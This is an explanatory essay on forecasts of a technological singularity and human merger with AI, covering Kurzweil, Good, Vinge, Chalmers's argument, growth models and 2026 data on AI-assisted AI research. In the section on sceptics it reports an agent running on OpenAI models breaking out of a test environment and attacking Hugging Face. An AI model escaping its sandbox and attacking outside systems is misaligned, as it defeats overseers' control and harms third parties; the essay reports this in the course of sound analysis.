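# Merging with AI after a technological singularity: what the scenario says and how plausible it is as a forecast

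## What is the claim, and what is a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes human affairs faster than people can follow or control. Some forecasters expect one within about fifty years and predict that humans will survive it by merging with artificial intelligence (AI), joining their minds to machines so closely that the two act as one thinker. They suggest that a device could link the brain to a computer, that surgeons could gradually replace brain tissue with artificial parts, or that a computer could run the whole mind, which is called uploading.

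The best-known version of the claim comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the effective merger of humans and computers around 2045. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, keeps both dates. In a radio interview that year, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can do, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He traced this prediction back to 1999 and said AGI would probably arrive early. By 2045, he expected a wireless link to connect the brain to the cloud, so that people would receive answers as thoughts instead of typing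 questions into a phone.

On this account, the merger is itself the singularity rather than something that follows it. In other versions, AI first surpasses humans, who then merge with it to keep up. The two are easy to confuse, but they carry different risks of being wrong. Kurzweil puts sixteen years between machines matching humans and humans merging with them, so his forecast holds only if those machines do nothing in the meantime that makes the merger impossible or pointless.

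A *forecast* is a claim that something will happen, with a date or a probability, that someone can later score. A *scenario* is a coherent account of how the future could go, without a probability. An event is *possible* if nothing known rules it out, *plausible* if current knowledge makes it credible enough to deserve examination, and *probable* if it is more likely to happen than not. Kurzweil makes a forecast because he gives dates, but anyone scoring it in 2045 will have to decide how much of a person's thinking must happen outside the skull for that person to count as merged.

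### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. For example, the function 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his 1958 memoir of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a function comes as close as one likes to any value within every region around an essential singularity, however small. It is unclear from Ulam's one sentence whether von Neumann had this technical sense in mind. The sentence attributes the change to the pace of technology in general, with no mention of thinking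 machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in a 1965 paper, defining it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, joined the two ideas under the name still used today, the technological singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He expected its creation to cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He saw four ways it might happen. A single computer, or a large network of them, might become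 superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. The fourth way, and the most relevant to merging, was that links between computers and people might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent. So merging entered the literature as a possible cause of the singularity as well as a way of living through one.

### Three meanings that people run together

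By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to separate them. Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that researches the dangers of advanced AI, found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger claim that went beyond it (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The school of accelerating change, where he puts Kurzweil, argues that people expect about as much change in future as they have already lived through, and that this is too little because each technology helps to produce the next. In its strong form, the claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict when a given machine will arrive. Kurzweil gets his dates this way. In his Science Friday interview, he described a graph of how much computation a dollar buys, from less than a hundred-thousandth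 of a calculation per second in 1939 to 135 billion at the latest point. The graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by the same amount. He estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and extended the line to get 2029.

Yudkowsky calls the school that treats the singularity as a limit to prediction the Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole that light inside cannot cross. He attributes it to Vinge. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can say anything about that future, because a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Someone would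 have to play at its level to know where it will move.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can then produce greater intelligence, they form a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both) who use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reaches physical limits.

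Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, predicting what 2099 will be like by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that such predictions are impossible, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress would accelerate beyond the trend.

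The merger claim is open to this problem. Suppose a forecaster holds that the singularity will come in 2045 because computing follows a smooth curve, that it will consist of machines redesigning themselves at electronic speed, and that people will live afterwards as hybrids of brain and computer. The date depends on the smooth curve, but the redesign would bend that curve, and a strict limit to prediction would rule out the description of life afterwards. The forecaster can avoid these conflicts by keeping only the core claims, which are compatible: change is speeding up, smarter minds would make the future strange, and better minds could build better minds. But the core claims don't imply a date, or that merging is more likely than other outcomes.

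Yudkowsky's scheme sorts arguments better than it sorts authors, and Vinge belongs in all three categories. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on the curve of hardware progress, which he called "amazingly steady", and that is a Kurzweil argument. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to create still more intelligent entities in ever less time, which is Good's argument. He also called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". When a sentence uses the word "singularity", it helps to ask which of the three arguments would have to be true for the sentence to hold.

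### Looking fifty years ahead

Fifty years from December 2026 is 2076, and a forecaster who looks that far has a question to settle before any other: does a singularity come first? Kurzweil's 2045 falls 31 years short of the horizon. The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let *p* be the probability of a singularity before 2076, and let X be anything one wants to predict about that year, such as whether most adults work for wages. Then

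P(X) = *p* × P(X, given a singularity) + (1 − *p*) × P(X, given none).

Present trends in population, income or internet use bear mainly on the last term. A forecaster who sets *p* at 30 per cent can use them for the term that carries 70 per cent of the weight, but needs another basis for the rest. How far trends help with the other term depends on what "singularity" means. If it means only accelerating change, one can still extrapolate, using a curve rather than a straight line. If it means an intelligence explosion, the old curve no longer holds, and if it means a strict limit to prediction, no other curve can replace it. If merging with AI requires a singularity, the probability of merging by 2076 cannot exceed *p*.

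Most people who make fifty-year forecasts never do this calculation. *Experts Optimistic About the Next 50 Years of Digital Life* (Stansberry, Anderson and Rainie, 2019) is a large collection of such forecasts, gathered from 530 technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists for the Pew Research Center and Elon University. To mark the fiftieth anniversary of the first connection between two computers on the network that became the internet, the survey asked where digital life would be in 2069. Of the respondents, 72 per cent expected individuals' lives to change for the better as a result, 25 per cent expected change for the worse and 3 per cent expected no significant change. The sample was not random, so the percentages describe only these 530 people. They also don't measure belief in a singularity, because Pew did not ask about one, and its wording (what will "evolve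 and be recognizable from today's internet?") encouraged people to predict continuity.

The written answers are more informative than the percentages, and many of them extend present trends. Newswise (2019) published a selection and dates the canvass to July and August 2018. Leonard Kleinrock, whose team made that first connection, predicted an internet as invisible as electricity, which people would use through speech, gestures and holograms with the help of software agents. Betsy Williams of the University of Arizona expected privacy to become a luxury that the rich pay extra for. Even the version of merging in these answers is mild. Susan Etlinger, an industry analyst, imagined digital technology embedded in the world and "to some extent, in ourselves".

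Other respondents described futures that include a break in the course of history. Baratunde Thurston, a futurist and former digital director of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, wrote a mock history in which a "hybrid human-networked intelligence" proves itself better than legislators in 2045 and replaces the US Congress. That is also Kurzweil's year for the singularity, though the match may be a coincidence. Judith Donath of Harvard described an artificially intelligent government that steers people's desires while they enjoy an illusion of liberty. The answers with a break differ clearly in form from the others. They are stories, and their writers don't claim to know what will happen. Jerry Michalski, founder of a consultancy on relationships in the economy, opened with "Many futures seem possible; I'll describe one", and then described software with legal rights. Jamais Cascio of the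 Institute for the Future gave three scenarios for AI in 2069 with no probabilities. In one of them, political and economic disasters in the 2040s have left people so distrustful of AI that it survives only in a minor and submissive role. None of these writers says "singularity" in the published extracts, and Thurston was plainly joking in part, so their answers are at best a stand-in for forecasts that assume one.

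In one of the trend answers, David Zubrow of Carnegie Mellon University told Stansberry and colleagues that by 2069 digital assistants might act on a person's behalf "with a degree of independence". AI companies were selling such agents by 2026, seven years into the half-century the forecast covered. This slightly supports the core claim about accelerating change, that people expect too little, but it is no evidence for the other two meanings of "singularity".

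### The announcements of 2026

During 2026, several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun or nearly begun. If they are right in the sense that Good or Vinge intended, a forecaster looking to 2076 can set *p* close to one and disregard the trends. So it matters what they meant, and their original words are less dramatic than the headlines.

The first claim came from Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI and the brain-implant maker Neuralink. LaPresse (2026) reported that he said on a podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". The event horizon is also an image for the limit to prediction, but Musk meant that nobody can turn back, and he went on to predict an era of abundance. He based the claim on exponential improvement in algorithms, chips and data, which is the accelerating-change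 sense of singularity. He repeated the claim often. Electrek (2026) quotes him as saying that "2026 is the year of the Singularity", and *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February he saw its beginning in a website where AI agents exchange posts. By the summer he was instead citing AI's abilities, saying it was "already superhuman at many things". This is closer to Good's definition, but superhuman ability at some tasks, which even a pocket calculator has, falls short of Good's requirement that the machine surpass people at *all* intellectual activities.

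Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used a more cautious image when he closed Google's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said that on his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". In a conversation at Stanford the same week, published by McDowell (2026), he described it as the era "that we will be in" around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. He put the effect at ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. This is again a claim about accelerating change, with some of Vinge's difference in kind ("a new human era"). Yudkowsky objected to definitions of this sort because they name a period without giving premises from which anything follows. Hassabis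 also called the world more than ten years off hard to predict, but a little later said that travel to the stars and the use of resources from across the solar system would really happen in ten, twenty or thirty years if the technology goes right.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew the most attention when he said on a podcast in late July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." He did not define the term. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which would make the statement a claim about an intelligence explosion. Altman's earlier writing suggests a weaker claim. His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" used the terms "event horizon" and "takeoff", which is the field's word for the start of self-improvement. But he made clear, as Fortune (2025) noted, that he was not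 yet talking about completely automated self-improvement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises his theory as a gradual transformation in which each new capability becomes routine. On balance, accelerating change is the better reading of the podcast statement too.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses "singularity" to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that humans struggle to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). In May he asked in his newsletter how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*), and on 17 October he told finance officials at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that "The singularity is here". His evidence fits his definition: solutions that AI systems have proposed to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers have designed with AI,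 and laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely. He quoted Vinge on discarding our models and called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon". Yet he also presented a forecast, made by one of Anthropic's own models, that under certain conditions US output could rise from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 (Report, 2026, *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers*). Forecasting national output after the singularity has begun is inconsistent with a strict limit on prediction. Clark's singularity is accelerating change with a partial feedback loop, since he also says that AI is contributing to its own development.

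Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "singularity" and speaks of "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That may be the most accurate label for what they are all describing. According to the same article, the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. In August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers.

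Much of the sceptics' reply therefore doesn't address what the executives most likely meant, though it does address what many listeners understood. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) objected that AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter, which counts against an intelligence explosion but not against accelerating change. In July, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Responding to that incident, Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that humans had assigned, and OpenAI could shut them down.

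The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined the term. The complaint was fair to Musk and Altman but a little unfair to Hassabis, whose "foothills" Marcus does call the safer phrase. Marcus also suspected salesmanship, and Musk did have a financial interest, since his January claim coincided with a $20 billion funding round for xAI. (Clark admits that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it.) Marcus then tested the definitions. He argued that human control has not ended, because people can still switch the systems off. He also argued that Good's machine does not exist, because by his count current AI managed at most two of the ten feats he had listed as tests of whether AI matches the best humans. Kurzweil's singularity is the moment when people join with AI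 through brain-computer interfaces and become much smarter, and Marcus wrote of it, "We are clearly not there yet". He expects the interfaces to improve greatly, but thinks that reaching what Kurzweil dreams of may take many decades or even centuries.

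## Could AI set off a runaway growth in intelligence?

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, with each machine designing a better one. Many versions of the merger scenario need this feedback loop, because it explains why people would have to merge with AI to keep up with it. But Good's argument doesn't justify his certainty, because the machine might take longer to design its successor than people took to design the machine, or the successor might be better by a smaller margin.

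In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

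1. Before long, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI++ before too long.

To be conservative, Chalmers set generous time limits. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and the conclusion allows for the combined time of all three steps. This matters for a forecast about 2076, because every premise could be true even if AI++ did not arrive until 2250.

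A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people deciding not to build AI+, governments forbidding it, or an AI+ seeing that a successor is not in its interest. The term excludes a lack of capacity. If a machine isn't clever enough to design a better one, a premise of the argument is false. If the term covered every obstacle, the conclusion would be trivially true. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason a singularity would not happen. His conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters, so turning it into a forecast requires a probability that none will occur, which he doesn't give.

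Chalmers offers two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine that obeys physical laws, and a computer could in principle simulate such a machine. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which avoids the dispute over whether a simulated brain would really think. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Two leading sceptics about the intelligence explosion don't contest the premise that there will be AI. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

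The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain into a computer, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. He argued that machine learning is extendible, because once it has produced AI, someone will soon improve the learning algorithm. Walsh replied that progress in learning algorithms had been neither quick nor easy, and that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, for example, but those systems had done nothing to improve deep learning. This was a fair description of AI in 2016. By 2026 AI systems were writing code for AI research and helping to choose its next steps, so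 the dispute is now about how much this help matters.

The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers defines δ (delta) as the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator, and argues that if each machine creates another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Growth continues if a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, but levels off if the next gains are 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent.

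In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers later responded to 26 commentaries on his paper. He wrote that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries had focused on it. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument he had heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion.

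### The mathematics of an explosion

The best-known calculation concerns speed. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, published the idea in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the following two take six months. The total is

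2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. The thirtieth doubling makes the computers a billion times faster than at the start, and it comes about a tenth of a second before the four years are up.

If each doubling takes longer than the last (2 years, then 3, then 4½), the total time grows without limit and there is no explosion. The same is true if every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. Shortening intervals don't guarantee an explosion either, because they may shrink too slowly. For example, intervals of 2 years, 1 year, ⅔ of a year, ½ a year and so on have an infinite sum.

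A mind can become faster without becoming more intelligent. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Marcus Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if a simulated society and its surroundings speed up together, its inhabitants will notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. Chalmers accepts that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but he thinks they work well together. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years.

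The general form is a differential equation. Let *A* be the level of AI technology. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ᵖ.

The left side is the rate at which *A* grows, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how strongly the level already reached helps to raise it further. (It has nothing to do with the *p* that earlier stood for the probability of a singularity.) Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *cA*ᵖ⁻¹, and there are three cases:

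- If *p* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. *A* grows for ever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If *p* equals 1, the percentage growth rate is constant and growth is exponential.
- If *p* is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with *A*. Growth is then hyperbolic, and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date.

Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before, so Yudkowsky's example is the case *p* = 2. If the first doubling takes two years, the equation gives these results:

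| *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow about a thousandfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 150 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 15 years | 30 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | just under 4 years | 4 years |

Growth eventually becomes infinite at *p* = 1.1 but not at *p* = 1, yet the times they take to reach the first thousandfold increase differ by only five years. Whether *p* is above 1 would therefore matter less to people living through the growth than how far above 1 it is.

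The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar equations in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides the design effort going into AI, which he calls optimisation power, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further gain. If AI does the design work, the effort grows with *A*, and constant recalcitrance gives *p* = 1. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as the inverse of the system's power. This gives *p* = 2. In the Bostrom model that Thorstad describes, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite about three days later.

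Nobody in this debate expects intelligence to become literally infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) reserves the word "singularity" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, as distinct from growth that outpaces any exponential but stays finite at every date. Most writers use the word more loosely, and Walsh complains that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but they expect friction and finite resources to make it level off in an S-curve far short of the singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) adds random deviations to a hyperbolic model and shows that large enough ones can prevent the singularity it would otherwise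 predict. The practical question is how far AI would get before *p* dropped below 1. Hutter points out that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that even growth that stopped there would leave a vastly different world.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Yudkowsky's calculation produces an intelligence explosion by repeatedly halving the time between improvements. Walsh's simplest objection applies the same series to the size of the improvements. If a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and its successive improvements add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, it can improve itself infinitely many times without ever reaching 2.

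There are reasons to expect gains in intelligence to shrink. Walsh quotes Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote with Mark Greaves in 2011 about a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Allen and Greaves believed that this slows progress towards understanding cognition. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chip capacity kept doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, only because the industry put in more people and money.

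Thorstad cites a more general objection from Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, that anyone who extends a period of accelerating growth may miss the point where it flattens, as world population growth did. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so a good fit to past data can't show which curve the growth is following. Modis had earlier criticised Kurzweil's data for a lack of scientific rigour, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

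These cases are good evidence that ideas get harder to find. They are weaker evidence against an explosion, because researchers in those fields did not multiply as a result of their own discoveries. Progress in chips survived an eighteenfold fall in productivity because the industry kept adding researchers, and in Good's scenario the technology itself supplies the extra researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this contest between harder problems and greater effort as a sum. In their basic model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train an AI system to a given level, and

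*p* = *s* + (*a* × *r*).

Here *s* is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when existing know-how rises by 1 per cent and AI's capabilities stay constant. If ideas are getting harder to find, *s* is below 1, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1. The product *a* × *r* is the loop through AI itself, where *a* is how much AI's capabilities rise when algorithms improve and *r* is how much discovery speeds up when those capabilities rise. If *s* were 0.4, for example, *a* × *r* would have to exceed 0.6 for growth to accelerate by itself. Allen, Walsh and Thorstad give reasons to think that *s* is low, but they don't measure the loop, which hardly existed when Allen and Walsh wrote.

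Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He notes that small differences in people's design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed the computer, for example, while the average person has designed nothing comparable. Thorstad makes two good objections. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, so it is no guide to what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is different from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. This lack of evidence is a sound reason to withhold belief in growth over many orders of magnitude. It doesn't show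 that growth would stop near the human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence.

In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers also describes a fallback that doesn't need the proportionality thesis. In it, machines never become much more intelligent than the best humans but do become far faster and more numerous. He writes that if a system achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, the gap between it and humans would be "at least human:dog", if not human to mouse.

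Roman Yampolskiy answered each of Walsh's six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and still reached similar conclusions, though he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. They disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest, since Walsh only called a singularity improbable.

### Is there one quantity that grows?

Everything so far assumes that intelligence can be measured as a number that rises, which some critics deny. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it will distort what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about. He also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the idea of intelligence. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can create still better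 ones, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises along with G. Runaway growth in G would then mean runaway growth in H.

This turns the objection into an empirical question about which abilities improve together. Better programming ability might also improve mathematical reasoning, but Chalmers is less sure about wisdom or the ability to make peace. For the merger scenario, H would have to include neuroscience and medicine, where researchers often have to wait for living tissue to respond.

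A subtler difficulty is that whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hutter shows that a change of scale can also make steady growth look explosive. Suppose a chess program's strength, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*), its strength "explodes" as it approaches perfection, even though the program is still improving steadily. So a claim that *p* is above 1 means little until someone says what *A* measures. Cunningham and colleagues' definition largely avoids this problem because people can count computations. By one such measure, the training needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

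Thorstad uses the question of scale to argue against the singularity. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in hardware. The games are weak evidence, however, because players' Elo ratings are logarithmic. Under the standard formula, every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. The objection is stronger for weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

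### Bottlenecks

A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, so the whole becomes only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar in AI research, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while the parts that AI can improve still matter, then stalls because the other parts limit it. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its efficiency.

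The most disputed bottleneck is experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. If thousands of AI researchers had to share the same chips, many would be waiting for results. A central question is therefore whether clever researchers would need fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate this from past data, but their results were inconclusive. More AI researchers also help little when one experiment depends on the result of another. Phil Trammell, another co-author, argued in a July 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

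Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they bring much benefit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this possibility with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. In that model, even brilliant automated research on a fixed number of chips would soon stop making AI more capable.

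The main reply is that the number of chips is not fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and this forms a second loop around the first. By one estimate, the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. The second loop is slower than the first, though, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres, and the public can object. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, which is a mild case of Chalmers's motivational defeater. Chalmers accepted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

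### Has the loop closed?

AI clearly helps with AI research, but that alone doesn't establish runaway growth in intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI taking a growing part in research from a sustained process in which each round of improvement adds to the capacity for more. Cunningham and colleagues set a test they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress must speed up even if an AI company adds no people or chips. On their account, even fully automating AI research would not be enough to meet this test if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

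Almost all of the relevant figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two results are compatible, because if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only a third faster. That calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger.

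Other company figures also suggest heavy use of AI, but are weaker evidence about speed. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report from April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this measures the volume of code rather than its value. In a comparison of choices about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

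People are poor judges of their own productivity, and sources with less at stake give lower figures. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems and employs Cunningham, published a survey in May 2026 in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, though these are also self-estimates. In 2025, METR measured experienced software developers' work directly and found that AI made them less productive, but the tools have improved a great deal since then.

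Cunningham and colleagues combined such figures into the most explicit test so far. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which would mean that 1 per cent more effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency. They estimate from the relation between computing power and index scores that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the score by 6.5 points. The loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

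To estimate the actual gain, they took the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, and assumed that research productivity rose fourfold over that range, as Anthropic's staff reported for themselves. That is about 9 per cent per point, which puts the loop at roughly 60 per cent of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The range from METR's survey would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

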